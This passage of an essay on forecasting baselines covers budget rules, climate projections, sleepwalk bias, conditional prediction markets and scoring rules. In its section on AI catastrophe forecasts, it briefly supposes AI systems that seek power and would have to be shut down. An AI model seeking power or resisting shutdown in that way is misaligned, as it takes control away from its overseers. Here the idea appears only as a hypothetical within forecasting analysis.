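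The choice of baseline also allowed the Senate to make the tax cuts permanent. The Senate used a procedure that lets a simple majority pass a budget bill, but doesn't allow the bill to increase deficits beyond the period the budget covers, normally ten years. Permanent tax cuts would have broken that rule when measured against current law, but they added nothing to later deficits when measured against current policy.

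Supporters reasonably argued that current policy was the better forecast, because few people in Washington expected Congress to let taxes rise on most households. The statute is also inconsistent, because it has the CBO assume that large spending programmes such as food assistance continue after they expire, but that most expiring tax cuts end.

In 2017, Congress gave the tax cuts an end date partly to lower their cost under a current-law baseline, which included no cost for the years after 2025. In 2025, it switched to a current-policy baseline, which also included no cost for those years because the cuts were already existing policy. The official cost used to apply the budget rules therefore left those years out at both votes. Using current law both times would have counted them in 2025, and using current policy both times could have counted them in 2017 if Congress had then treated the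 cuts as permanent. The objection to switching baselines is therefore stronger than any claim that one baseline is the true one.

### Fuel duty

The British equivalent of the CBO is the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which produces the official forecasts that governments use to check whether they are meeting their own limits on borrowing and debt. The OBR must base these forecasts on the government's stated policy, and the law that set it up does not allow it to consider the effect of alternative policies. This restriction usually makes little difference, but it has made the forecast for fuel duty, a tax on petrol and diesel, wrong in the same direction for more than a decade.

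The UK government's stated policy is to raise fuel duty every year with inflation. It last raised the duty in January 2011. That March it cut the rate to 57.95 pence a litre, and successive chancellors then cancelled the planned increases. In March 2022 the government cut the rate by another 5 pence, a measure meant to last a year. At the end of 2025 the rate was still 52.95 pence. Yet in each forecast the Office for Budget Responsibility has had to assume that the temporary cut will end on schedule and that annual rises will follow.

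If inflation were 3% and the government restored the 5 pence, four annual rises would bring the rate to about 65 pence, 23% above 52.95 pence. Fuel duty raises around £24 billion a year, so a chancellor could count on an extra £5 billion to £6 billion a year, as long as drivers bought the same amount of fuel. These figures are an illustration, not an OBR estimate. The chancellor can plan other spending around that money and still appear to meet the government's limits. When the rise is due, the chancellor freezes the duty, which looks like a new concession to motorists, and postpones the rise to the following year, so the forecast again includes the extra revenue.

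### What a fixed rule buys

Assuming that current policy continues spares official forecasters from having to predict what politicians will do. If the OBR assumed that the fuel duty rise would never happen, it would be officially telling the public that the chancellor's announced policy was insincere. Without the rule, the CBO would have had to predict in 2024 who would win the election and what the winners would do about taxes. People would have a reason to pressure officials who made such judgements, and anyone who disliked the results could call them partisan, with some justification. Some modellers do try to predict future policy, but few of them depend for their funding on the politicians whose decisions they are predicting.

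A rule also makes the assumption reproducible. Anyone, whatever their politics, can look up in the tax code that the 2017 cuts were set to expire after 2025. For the Stated Policies scenario, someone at the IEA has to decide which strategy documents to believe, and for the UN's "planned" measures, a ministry has to decide whether its own proposals have a realistic chance. Those judgements may be good, and the resulting projections may well be more accurate, but they are harder for an outsider to check. When Washington complained about the IEA's choice of scenarios, the agency could not cite a statute to justify it.

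The rule did not keep politics out of the Senate's budget estimates in 2025, because the senators changed the baseline themselves. But the CBO could publish the current-law figure next to the current-policy one, so anyone could see that the difference came from the baseline.

Forecasters who assume that current policy continues must sometimes publish numbers they don't expect to come true. This is tolerable if readers know about the assumption. A worse problem is that governments learn the rule and write policy to suit it, setting expiry dates for tax cuts they mean to keep and scheduling tax rises they mean to cancel. The errors then systematically make the public finances look healthier than they are likely to be, so averaging over many years doesn't remove them.

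Forecasters can address much of this problem by publishing a second projection that assumes a different policy. The CBO regularly estimates what deficits would be if Congress extended expiring tax cuts, without predicting whether it will. The OBR has less freedom to do this, but it lists the planned fuel duty rises among the risks to its forecast, and a reader who knows that governments have repeatedly cancelled such rises can subtract the revenue from them.

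## Projections that include the expected response

A reader who subtracts the planned fuel duty rises from the British forecast replaces the government's stated policy with a guess about what chancellors will do. If she thinks another freeze is 90% likely, she should count only a tenth of the extra revenue. She is then using an expected-response baseline, which includes the further action the forecaster expects people to take.

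A projection that includes the expected response is an unconditional forecast with explicit weights, like the 25% in the virus example. Assuming only the most likely response, that governments act, would give 10% and leave out the cases in which they don't, which account for 18 of the 25 percentage points.

A minister who measures the response against the 25% projection will conclude that it reduces the risk by 15 percentage points, although the reduction is 50 points compared with not responding.

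A forecaster can state a 70% chance of a response to a virus, but assigning probabilities to a century of climate policy in nearly two hundred countries is much harder.

### Extending the trend

Raftery, Zimmer and colleagues (2017), in *Less than 2 °C warming by 2100 unlikely*, took the weights from past behaviour. They split each country's CO2 emissions into three factors:

emissions = population × GDP per person × carbon intensity

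Carbon intensity is the CO2 emitted per unit of GDP. The team used the UN's probabilistic projections for population and fitted a statistical model of GDP per person and carbon intensity to data from 1960 to 2010. In their forecast, GDP per person grows by about 1.8% a year and carbon intensity falls by about 1.9%, so their effects on emissions nearly cancel. The median forecast is 3.2°C of warming by 2100, with a 90% range of 2.0°C to 4.9°C and a 5% chance of staying below 2°C.

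The model includes no future laws, but past laws helped lower carbon intensity, so extending the trend amounts to assuming that countries will keep adding measures at roughly the old pace. The trend is therefore an expected-response baseline for someone who expects future effort to resemble past effort. It doesn't account for people trying harder as the danger becomes clearer, and the team left out a sudden shift to cheap clean energy because they considered it speculative.

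The method was tested by fitting it to data up to 1980, 1990 and 2000 and forecasting emissions up to 2010. Actual emissions stayed within the 90% ranges, though after 2000 they rose faster than the median forecasts, largely because of China. This is encouraging, but the longest test covers 30 years and the forecast covers 90.

Liu and Raftery (2021), in *Country-based rate of emissions reductions should increase by 80%*, added data up to 2015 and improved the temperature model. The median fell to 2.8°C. They also gave conditional forecasts for the pledges that countries had made under the Paris Agreement, most of them for 2030:

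| What countries do | Median warming in 2100 | 90% range | Chance of staying below 2°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow current trends | 2.8°C | 2.1–3.9°C | 5% |
| Meet their pledges, then return to the old trend | 2.6°C | 2.0–3.4°C | 12% |
| Meet their pledges and continue at that pace | 2.3°C | 1.8–2.9°C | 26% |
| The same, but the United States follows its old trend | 2.4°C | 1.9–3.1°C | 18% |

On current trends, the model gave the United States a 2% chance of meeting its pledge and China a 16% chance. The 26% in the table is therefore conditional on an outcome that has at most a 2% chance under the same model. The model's unconditional forecast is the 5% figure.

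*Probabilistic projections of increased heat stress driven by climate change*, a 2022 study of dangerous heat, reused the emissions method, still with data up to 2015. *High radiative forcing climate scenario relevance analyzed with a ten-million-member ensemble* uses a different method and projects a median of 2.9°C, with a 12% chance of staying below 2°C. It compares this with a median of 5.1°C from a study 15 years earlier, and attributes most of the improvement at the high end to technology and policy. However, the earlier study's title describes its emissions as "without policy", so part of the fall in the median may come from a change in the assumed response.

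### Policy as a reaction

*Determinants of emissions pathways in the coupled climate–social system* (Moore, Lacasse and colleagues, 2022) presents a model in which people can do more to cut emissions as the world warms. Each simulated year, people notice unusual weather, and some of them move between supporting climate policy, opposing it and being neutral. They also tend to adopt the opinions of those around them. Growing support raises the price of emitting carbon, though political institutions resist the change. The higher price cuts emissions and can make clean technology cheaper as firms gain experience, and the remaining emissions warm the next year's climate. In some runs, people compare the weather only with the past eight years, so they get used to the heat and stop noticing it.

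The team fitted parts of the model to opinion polls and carbon prices in nine rich countries from 2013 to 2020, and to the effect of Sweden's carbon price. They then ran it 100,000 times with different settings and sorted the results into five groups:

| Group | Share of runs | Average warming, 2091–2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Modal path: emissions peak in the early 2030s | 48.4% | 2.3°C |
| Aggressive action: support spreads fast | 28.2% | 1.8°C |
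| Technical challenges: policy tightens but technology disappoints | 18.0% | 3.0°C |
| Delayed recognition: policy tightens only after 2040 | 3.6% | 3.1°C |
| Little and late: policy waits until after 2080 | 1.8% | 3.6°C |

Without any climate policy, the model projects 3.9°C of warming. About 28% of runs stay below 2°C, which the modal path alone does not show.

These shares are not firm probabilities, because for ten of the 22 settings the team gave every value within a range the same chance, and other ranges would have produced other shares. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that Sweden may not be typical. They keep each run's settings fixed until 2100, so no country reforms its political institutions. The model allows for alarm at the weather, but the polls suggested that such alarm has had little influence on opinion, and much of the reaction comes from people influencing one another.

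*Charting pathways to climate change mitigation in a coupled socio-climate model* (2019) argued for models in which emissions respond to what people learn from one another. *Climate-denying rumor propagation in a coupled socio-climate model* (2025) extends this approach to the spread of rumours.

The trend gives a 5% chance of staying below 2°C and the reaction model gives 28%. The climate calculations differ too, but much of the gap probably comes from different assumptions about how people will respond. Raftery and colleagues emphasise that carbon intensity has improved steadily for decades, while Moore and colleagues point to abrupt changes such as the fall of coal power in Britain and the rise of electric cars in Norway. Climate Action Tracker's finding that climate action has stalled since 2021 so far supports the expectation of gradual change. It is strongest as evidence against the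 "aggressive action" runs, in which policy tightens quickly during the 2020s. The modal path is still consistent with the finding, since emissions on that path don't peak until the 2030s.

### Forecasting a few weeks ahead

Epidemic forecasters can avoid much of this guesswork by forecasting only the period before new measures can take effect. *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* (Bracher, Wolffram and colleagues, 2021), which Boeken and colleagues mention, collected weekly forecasts of cases and deaths from thirteen teams between October and December 2020, for up to four weeks ahead. The organisers fixed the rules beforehand. They concentrated on the one-week and two-week forecasts because a government order takes time to reduce infections, and the reduction takes more time to show up in the figures.

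Even two weeks turned out to be long. In early November cases in Germany levelled off, presumably because of a partial lockdown and new testing rules, while many models had them still rising. The organisers compared the forecasts with the naive assumption that each week's number would simply repeat the last known one. For Germany, the average errors were:

| | Median of the teams' forecasts | Naive assumption |
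|---|---|---|
| Cases, one week ahead | 11,534 | 18,475 |
| Cases, two weeks ahead | 37,620 | 32,690 |
| Deaths, one week ahead | 200 | 479 |
| Deaths, two weeks ahead | 334 | 835 |

Deaths were easier to forecast because they lag behind infections, so a new order takes longer to affect them. One of the entries that adjusted quickly to the levelling-off was a panel of human forecasters, who could read about the lockdown before it affected the case numbers. (Two models that ignored the measures also adjusted quickly.)

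The more slowly a response takes effect, the further ahead a forecaster can safely look without making assumptions about it. Global temperature reacts so slowly to emissions that a forecast for 2030 needs hardly any assumption about next year's laws. With a new virus, a forecaster can leave out the response for only a week or two.

### Sleepwalk bias

Anyone who forecasts further ahead has to guess how hard people will try to prevent a disaster. In *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*, Stefan Schubert (2016) argues that forecasters usually guess too low, imagining that people will sleepwalk into disasters they would in fact see coming and work hard to avert.

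Schubert suggests two causes. Extending a trend is easier than working out how people will act to break it, and speakers blur the difference between predicting a disaster and warning that it will happen unless somebody acts. (The essay separately suggests that predictions persuade better than warnings.) Only the first cause is strictly an error of judgement. A speaker who meant "unless we act" hasn't underestimated the response, because they never forecast it.

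The essay's examples are Marx's belief that the ruling classes would fail to avert a revolution, predictions of environmental disaster and resource shortages, and the millennium bug. If Quiggin is right that the millennium bug was never very dangerous, the alarming predictions failed because people overestimated the danger, and we can learn little from them about the response. Ehrlich's forecast of famine is a better example, because he predicted that no crash programme would prevent it.

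Readers of the essay replied by citing disasters such as the First World War, the sinking of the Titanic and the financial crisis of 2008. Schubert answered that his claim was about averages, and asked whether forecasters had wrongly expected somebody to act in these cases. That is the right question, because a disaster that everyone expected and nobody prevented is no evidence that people underestimate sleepwalking.

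The list of counterexamples still shows how easy it is to choose cases that suit either side. Bazerman's *Climate Change as a Predictable Surprise* studies events that surprise an organisation or a nation even though it had the information to anticipate them. Such events show that sleepwalking happens, but they can't show how common it is, because the category includes only failures.

COVID-19 seems to support Schubert's view. *Coronavirus as a test-run for X-risks*, a post from June 2020, collects predictions of worse outcomes, weaker measures or less compliance than had occurred by then. Its author was surprised by the strength of the reaction and attributes it to a strong short-term aversion to dying. But the author chose these predictions afterwards because they had erred in one direction. The forecasts that Bracher and colleagues collected under rules fixed in advance were too high for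 German cases in early November and mostly too low for German deaths in mid-December. Their sample is fairer, but forecasts for the next fortnight can reveal little about how people judge the response to a distant catastrophe.

Schubert later listed conditions that make sleepwalking more likely: the disaster arrives too quickly or is hard to see coming, voters have more pressing worries, countries are in conflict or each leaves the work to the others, or the problem is technically harder than it looked. Schubert guesses that people distinguish too little between dangers that meet these conditions and dangers that don't. This is more useful to a forecaster than the general claim, because it is a reason to adjust the forecast for each danger separately instead of making all of them slightly more optimistic.

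### What a fair test would need

Counting disasters is not enough. Suppose a forecaster gives each of a hundred viruses the usual 25%, and only about 12 or 13 end in catastrophe. Governments may have responded 95% of the time instead of 70%, which would be sleepwalk bias:

0.95 × 10% + 0.05 × 60% = 12.5%

Or they may have responded exactly as often as the forecaster expected, to viruses half as dangerous:

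0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 30% = 12.5%

A fair test therefore needs forecasts of the response itself, with a probability, a date and a definition of what counts. Before knowing the outcomes, researchers would have to collect every such forecast from a given source, including forecasts by people who expected others to act. They would then compare the forecast probabilities with how often people responded. If forecasters put the chance of a response at 50% and the true chance is 70%, researchers would need about fifty independent cases to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

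A reader of the essay asked for a representative sample of this kind but thought it would be hard to gather. Neither the essay's examples nor the COVID-19 collection is such a sample.

At least one forecast from the debate about AI could go into such a sample. Barnett (2023), in *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, criticises stories about AI that assume "an inattentive humanity", and gives a 60–90% probability that before 2035 the United States will adopt safety rules with sensible requirements for uncovering deception by the most powerful models. The forecast has a date, a place and a list of qualifying measures, although people could still argue about "sensible". *Will there be warning shots?* takes the opposite view, describing the response so far to alarming behaviour by AI systems as "a collective shrug". One of Barnett's signs of attention was President Biden's executive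 order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, so a test should also record whether a response lasts.

### If the audience relaxes

Suppose sleepwalk bias is real and a forecaster corrects for it. Ministers who had feared the virus now read that the risk is only 25%, conclude that others are dealing with it, and turn to something else. If the chance of a response falls from 70% to 50%, the risk rises to 35%. Schubert warned that optimistic predictions may defeat themselves just as pessimistic ones do. In principle, the forecaster can look for a figure that stays accurate after people read it, but that requires knowing how much the forecast will weaken their response.

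Relaxing looks like a simple mistake. If few cars crash at a sharp bend because drivers brake, the low number of crashes is no reason to stop braking. But the mistake is harder to see when many people share the work. Suppose the 70% chance of a response depends equally on a hundred agencies, so that each one that gives up lowers it by 0.7 percentage points. An agency that gives up alone raises the risk from 25% to 25.35%, and can truthfully say it made almost no difference. If all hundred give up for this reason, the risk rises to 60%.

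How much this matters depends on who reads the forecast. The simulated voters in Moore and colleagues' model react to the weather, their neighbours and new laws, but not to forecasts of their own behaviour. That is a fair simplification, since most of the public doesn't read climate journals. Barnett was writing for people who work on AI risk. While warning them not to become complacent, Barnett advised them to worry less about whether regulation would come and more about whether it would be good. That advice is safe if, as Barnett argues, progress in language models had prompted most of the new attention. If these readers' own campaigning had prompted it, following the advice would make regulation less likely.

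An expected-response baseline can still be useful despite this difficulty, but a forecaster should say whose efforts it includes and how the risk changes if those efforts stop. For the virus, a forecaster could say, "I put the risk at 25%, assuming governments keep taking the virus as seriously as they do now. If they stop, I put it at 60%."

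## Conditional questions on forecasting platforms

A forecaster who puts the risk from the virus at 25% if governments stay alert and at 60% if they lose interest has made two claims, at most one of which can be checked against what happens. Metaculus, a website where thousands of people forecast public events, has conditional questions for forecasts like these. Users enter probabilities rather than placing bets. Metaculus publishes a median that gives recent forecasts more weight, and scores forecasters once the outcome is clear.

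### How a conditional pair works

A conditional pair joins two yes-or-no questions that are already on the site. The parent question supplies the condition and the child question supplies the outcome. Metaculus explains the procedure with an example about the weather, which goes roughly like this:

1. Somebody chooses "Will it rain today?" as the parent and "Will it rain tomorrow?" as the child.
2. Each forecaster gives two probabilities of rain tomorrow, one in case it rains today and one in case it doesn't.
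3. It rains today. Metaculus annuls the "if no" branch, so nobody receives a score for it.
4. Tomorrow is dry. The "if yes" branch resolves No, and Metaculus scores it like any other question.

When Metaculus (2023) launched the format, its main example was about search engines. The parent question was whether Microsoft's Bing would have 5% of the market by March 2024, and the child question was whether Alphabet, which owns Google, would be worth less than $1 trillion by 2025. Forecasters put the chance of Alphabet falling below $1 trillion at 56% if Bing reached 5% and at 44% if it didn't. If Bing fell short and Alphabet still dropped below $1 trillion, Metaculus would annul the 56% and score the 44% as a forecast of something that happened.

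The overall chance of a decline should lie between those two figures, but people forecast the parent, the child and the pair separately, so the published medians may be inconsistent.

The gap between the two forecasts in a pair can be large even if the parent has no impact, because a single factor may drive both outcomes. The 12-point gap therefore may not measure the damage that Bing would do to Alphabet. Metaculus recommended pairs with such a shared factor, but the same announcement somewhat encouraged readers to treat the gap as an effect of the parent, because it presented pairs as a step towards measuring "the impact of particular events and policy decisions".

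Metaculus later allowed the answer to the child question to be a number or a date, such as the year when people reach Mars, but the parent still has to be a yes-or-no question. Comparing a strong response to the virus with a weak one and with none therefore requires more than one pair.

Metaculus' *Conditional Cup* (2023) was a tournament of conditional questions, with one new conditional pair a week from October 2023 to December 2024 and about sixty planned. Metaculus announced the winners in February 2025. That timetable suits questions about next year's politics better than questions about catastrophes. A March 2026 copy of the site's FAQ, in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus resolution council*, still has an entry for conditional pairs, which users can propose and moderators review.

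Conditional pairs about policy also depend on whether anyone can tell if the condition held. Metaculus annuls a question when the facts are clear but an assumption behind the question has failed, and resolves it as "ambiguous" when the facts are unclear. Forecasters get no score in either case. For the questions it considers most important, Metaculus can appoint a person or a panel to decide the resolution, including whether a response took place.

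### Betting on a condition

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed amount, say €1, if an event happens. A price of 25 cents suggests a probability of 25%. In the usual conditional version, traders get their money back if the condition isn't met. Someone who pays 60 cents for a contract on a catastrophe "if governments don't respond" gets the 60 cents back if governments do respond.

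Refunding trades when a condition fails causes a bookkeeping problem. *Futarchy would be better with combinatorial markets* (Bailey, 2025) gives the example of a trader who buys 100 shares at 50 cents, sells them at 75 cents, then withdraws the money and spends the €25 profit. If the condition then fails, the platform has to undo every trade, but the trader has already spent the profit. To prevent this, the platform has to hold profits until it knows whether the condition has been met.

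Bailey would instead sell a separate share for each combination of condition and outcome. With the original virus figures, in which a response is 70% likely, the prices would be:

| | Catastrophe | No catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Governments respond | 7 cents | 63 cents |
| Governments do not respond | 18 cents | 12 cents |

Exactly one of the four shares will pay €1, so no trades have to be undone. The risk of catastrophe without a response is the price of the catastrophe share in the bottom row divided by the row's total, 18/(18 + 12), or 60%.

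A trader can still make a bet that works like a refundable one. Suppose she wants to bet €60 that a catastrophe will follow if governments don't respond. She buys 60 of each share in the top row for €42, which guarantees her €60 back if they do respond. She spends the remaining €18 on 100 of the shares that pay if governments don't respond and a catastrophe follows. She could have made the same bet in a refundable market by buying 100 contracts at 60 cents each.

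This design also shows how likely traders think the response is, and lets them sell their positions before anyone decides whether to respond. The economist Robin Hanson had sketched it earlier in *Conditional Markets*, using shares on each combination of war and troop movement to compare the risk of war with and without the move. But the calculated figure is still an ordinary conditional probability, so the new design doesn't make it a better estimate of what a response would cause.

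### Questions about AI catastrophe

Some of the most relevant pairs come from a Forecasting Research Institute study. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI specialists and three superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) to find questions whose answers would change their minds about whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100. They collected 75. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) offers four pairs based on the most informative of these questions. The child question in each pair is whether AI will cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100.

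Manifold, a site where people bet with play money, has its own version. These are the probabilities of the same outcome in Manifold's *Conditional on the following events*:

| Condition | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| People shut down an AI system for seeking power before 2050 | 45% | 13% |
| AI causes "administrative disempowerment" before 2030 | 34% | 8% |
| Deep-learning revenue doubles every two years from 2023 to 2030 | 13% | 5% |
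| After an AI catastrophe before 2050, the response is insufficient | 66% | 4% |

Only two people had traded, so the figures are very little evidence of informed opinion. They are also hard to reconcile, because the first row implies an overall risk of at least 13% and the third implies at most 13%. Both can be right only if a shutdown has almost no chance of happening and the revenue is almost certain to keep doubling. In October 2025, 76 forecasters on Metaculus put the same outcome at 2%, on the question *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000 individuals?* by lbiii (2024).

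The table is more useful as a lesson in reading conditional figures. The risk of extinction is more than three times as high if people shut down a power-seeking system, even though a shutdown is a response to danger. A shutdown would be a sign that AI systems seek power, which is bad news about the systems that people haven't shut down. Surely neither trader thought that shutdowns cause extinction.

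The 62-point reduction in the last row has the same weakness if it is read as the effect of a good response, because worse catastrophes are probably harder to respond to well. "Insufficient" is also as vague as "without adequate mitigation" in a warning, so the gap could be large by definition unless the rules for settling the question name particular measures.

Metaculus also asks how likely an insufficient response is. For *If, before 2050, AI kills more than 1 million people* (2024), 23 forecasters put that chance at 75% in December 2024, and by October 2025 the forecast was 80%, with 34 forecasters. The response is the outcome in this question, rather than the condition. It is also the outcome in one of the first pairs that Metaculus offered, on whether the United States will restrict computing capacity before 2050 if machines match human intelligence by 2040. Many of the questions from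 a workshop that Metaculus held with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, also concerned the odds of a policy response under a stated condition. Forecasts like these can supply the weights for an unconditional forecast, as the 70% does for the virus, but they don't show what the response would achieve.

Two questions in Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures* concern a treaty between the United States and China that "controls or monitors AI development". Both could serve as parents in a pair about catastrophe:

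| | By 2030 | By 2035 | By 2040 | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both countries sign a treaty | 26% | 40% | 50% | 26 |
| Both countries are party to a treaty | 16% | 25% | – | 22 |

Part of the difference probably arises because a country can sign a treaty and never ratify it. Part may come from different people answering each question. The word "monitors" could cover anything from inspectors in data centres to an annual exchange of reports. A forecaster who expects the reports will see less difference between the two branches than one who expects the inspectors.

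Many conditional questions about catastrophe assume no particular response. *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* by will_aldred (2024) is conditional on someone building artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people across a wide range of tasks. About 140 forecasters put the chance of extinction at 2%. Each has to guess how governments and companies will respond, so the forecast is unconditional with respect to the response.

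### Why unlikely conditions attract little effort

Forecasters have little reason to work on a branch that Metaculus will probably annul. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, a forecaster's rank in a tournament depends on the sum of their scores over all its questions. If a day's research would raise someone's expected score by 20 points on an ordinary question, the same research would raise it by one point on a branch with a 5% chance of counting.

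Using money makes this worse, because traders could earn interest on it elsewhere. The Manifold newsletter, in *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, describes a hypothetical contract on a war by 2030 that sells for 50 cents and should cost 80, with a 50% chance that the market will refund all the bets. The writer wouldn't bother to correct the price when a savings account pays 4% a year. That seems too pessimistic for this case, since the expected profit is 60% if the condition holds, or 30% after allowing for refunds, against about 22% from five years of interest. But if the condition is only 5% likely, the expected profit falls to 3%, and a sensible trader leaves the wrong price alone. Someone who wants to manipulate the price can also do so cheaply, since the market will probably return the money.

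Bailey's design doesn't remove this problem, and may make it more obvious by displaying how unlikely the condition is. Bailey worries that traders who see that the condition is unlikely won't bother to correct the prices that depend on it.

The numbers of forecasters are weak evidence that people avoid questions likely to be annulled. On Metaculus, 332 people have forecast how long superintelligence will take to arrive after a weak form of AGI, a condition that many of them presumably think likely, but only 34 have answered the question about AI killing a million people. *Will human population size recover to 5 billion by 3000CE*, which is conditional on the population falling below 400 million by 2100, had 31 forecasters, though the long wait may also have put people off. However, the two treaty questions attracted even fewer people, despite having no condition that could annul them.

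### The coin experiment

Hanson wants to use conditional markets to make decisions. In futarchy, his proposed system of government, voters would decide what they want, such as fewer deaths from epidemics. Traders would then bet on how many people would die under each policy, and the government would adopt the policy whose market price implied the fewest deaths. This works only if that policy is also the one that would cause the best outcome.

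In June 2025 the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight argued that conditional prediction markets don't show what a decision would cause, because they estimate conditional probabilities rather than causal effects. One example is a market on nuclear war, conditional on President Trump ordering a no-fly zone over Ukraine. Traders would allow for the danger of American and Russian forces shooting at each other. They would also reason that a president who gave such an order was in an aggressive mood and might do other dangerous things. The price would include both, making the no-fly zone look more dangerous than it is.

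Dynomight argues that this problem remains even if the market makes the decision, so that nobody's mood can affect it. The argument uses a bent coin whose chance of landing heads is 40%, by everyone's best estimate. A contract pays $1 for heads, but the seller will first scan the coin and refund the buyer unless heads is at least 50% likely. Suppose the coin's true chance of heads is either 20% or 60%, with equal probability. The bet goes ahead only if it is 60%, so a buyer breaks even at 60 cents, although the average chance of heads is 40%. If the market price replaces the scanner and other traders are well informed, a high price is a sign that the coin is likely to land heads, so a buyer should again pay more than 40 cents.

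The distortion can even put the options in the wrong order. Dynomight imagines a market on two coins:

- Coin A lands heads 60% of the time.
- Coin B is a trick coin. There is a 59% chance that it always lands heads and a 41% chance that it always lands tails.

When trading ends, the organiser tosses the coin with the higher price and refunds all bets on the other one. Coin A is the better choice for anyone who wants heads. But if traders learn before trading ends whether coin B always lands heads or always lands tails, people who bought coin B can hardly lose. If the answer is heads, its price rises, the organiser tosses it and they win. If the answer is tails, its price collapses and they get their money back.

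Bailey set up this market on Manifold and arranged to reveal the nature of coin B 24 hours before trading closed. Traders quickly pushed coin B up to 90%, far above coin A, although everybody knew that coin A was more likely to land heads. Another user created more markets on the two coins to try to correct the prices, but this made no difference. The high price was reasonable because coin B would be worth nearly $1 if everyone were certain that the organiser would toss the right coin after the revelation. If there were a 14% chance of tossing the wrong one, coin B would be worth about $0.90.

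### Hanson's reply

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson agrees that the price of coin B was badly biased and that basing a decision on it would be a mistake. He had discussed the problem since 1999 as "decision selection bias". In his view, it arises only if traders set a price, new information may then arrive, and somebody later makes a decision that could depend on that information. Without the possibility of new information, the price of coin B would be 59 cents.

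He proposes several ways to prevent this. Organisers can let people with inside knowledge trade, so that the price reflects what the decision-makers know. They can announce the time of the decision shortly beforehand, so that traders know that no further news will affect it. They can also make some decisions at random, though this has its own drawback.

The experiment is consistent with this, since everyone knew what coin B was by the time trading closed, and the prices were right. Dynomight replied, in an answer Hanson reproduces, that the problem could easily last until the close. In a second version, a random number from 1 to 30 is drawn every day. A 1 ends trading immediately and brings the decision, a 2 reveals what coin B is, and any other number does nothing.

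Trading is equally likely to end before or after the revelation. In 200 runs, coin B would always land heads in 118 and always land tails in 82. Buyers of coin B win in the 118. Of the 82, they get a refund in 41, because the revelation comes in time, and lose in the other 41. The fair price is therefore 118/159, or 74 cents, until trading closes. If trading ends before the revelation, coin B is chosen, which lowers the chance of heads by only one percentage point. The loss can be larger in other cases. If coin B had only a 45% chance of always landing heads, its fair price would still be 62 cents, and it would be chosen over a coin that lands heads 60% of the time.

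Hanson's solution is to split the decision into daily choices. Just before each choice, a new market would price three options: toss coin A, toss coin B, or wait. No news could arrive between the pricing and that day's choice, so the first two prices would be 60 and 59 cents. If the organiser could wait until the coin's nature became known, waiting would give heads about 84% of the time, so it should have the highest price.

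The two largely agree about the coins. In the comments on the June post, Dynomight asked Hanson whether he was claiming that markets in general converge on causal effects. Hanson replied that they converge on the most profitable estimate, and declined to say which kind of probability a decision requires. Dynomight wants anyone who claims that futarchy works to state the extra assumptions. Hanson's conditions about timing and inside knowledge partly meet that request.

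They still disagree about how much the flaw matters in practice. The Manifold newsletter takes Hanson's side and compares the coin market to gerrymandering, a real abuse that doesn't discredit elections as such. It argues that the example is artificial because traders know the exact odds and expect new information before the decision. The exact odds are artificial, but the bias doesn't depend on them, and it is normal for news to arrive before a decision. Governments facing a virus, for example, wait for the first hospital figures before deciding whether to close schools.

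### If there is no AI treaty

The question "If there is no AI treaty, will there be a catastrophe?" fits easily into a conditional pair. The parent question could be whether the United States and China sign a treaty by 2035, and the child question whether AI kills more than a million people by 2050. The "if no" figure would help someone who learns in 2035 that there is no treaty and wants to know how worried to be, but it could badly mislead the negotiators.

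Suppose, for illustration, that a treaty would make no difference to the risk, which depends only on whether relations between the two countries are friendly or hostile. The risk is 4% if they are friendly and 20% if they are hostile, and friendly countries are much more likely to sign. Out of a thousand possible futures:

| | Friendly | Hostile | Catastrophes | Observed risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
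| Treaty | 350 | 50 | 14 + 10 = 24 | 6% |
| No treaty | 150 | 450 | 6 + 90 = 96 | 16% |

In this example, a treaty is 40% likely, as in the Metaculus forecast for 2035, and good forecasters would put the risk of catastrophe at 6% with a treaty and 16% without one. A campaigner could then announce that a treaty would cut the risk by ten points, even though it would do nothing. The error can also go the other way, as with the shutdown of a power-seeking system. If a frightening accident persuades governments to sign, the forecasts could make the treaty look less effective than it is.

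This question also has the timing problem that Hanson warns about. People would forecast now, and governments would decide later, using years of news about AI that the forecasters hadn't seen. His remedies are difficult to apply here. Diplomats and intelligence officials are unlikely to get permission to bet on what they know, and no government will decide on a treaty at random. Opening a market a few days before a parliament votes on a finished text is more realistic, but the forecasts would then be conditional on that text failing that day. This is a much weaker condition than having no treaty at all, because parliament might pass a better one the following year.

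Even a perfect forecast of what would happen without a treaty would include the expected effects of any other responses, such as strict national laws or companies' testing of their models, so it wouldn't be a no-action baseline. If the catastrophe were extinction, traders who bet on it could never collect, which would tend to make the market price too low.

The question's writer can remove some of the bias by adding to the condition. They could ask for separate figures for friendly and hostile relations. In the example, these would be 4% and 20% with or without a treaty, which would show that the treaty has no effect. They could also separate futures in which AI has already caused a serious accident from those in which it hasn't. But each addition makes the condition less likely to be met and gives forecasters less reason to work on the question. A question about what happens if two friendly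 countries fail to sign a treaty after a serious accident might attract very few traders, even if it is well designed.

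## Scoring a forecast whose condition was never met

A conditional question can attract many forecasters without ever testing their most important estimate. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of catastrophe from a virus at 60% if governments don't respond, and governments then respond. A platform such as Metaculus annuls the forecast for no response, so the forecaster could have entered almost any number without affecting their score.

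How much this matters depends on how forecasters earn their scores. A scoring rule is a formula that rewards a forecaster according to the probability stated and what then happened. One of the most common is the Brier score. If f is the forecast, and y is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, the score is −(f − y)², so that 0 is perfect and −1 is the worst possible. Someone who forecasts f for an event with a true probability of p can expect, on average,

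−(f − p)² − p(1 − p)

The first term is a penalty for misstating the probability, and it is zero when f = p. A scoring rule is called proper if forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. The second term reflects how hard the event is to predict. It adds a penalty of 0.25 points for a coin toss and none for a certainty.

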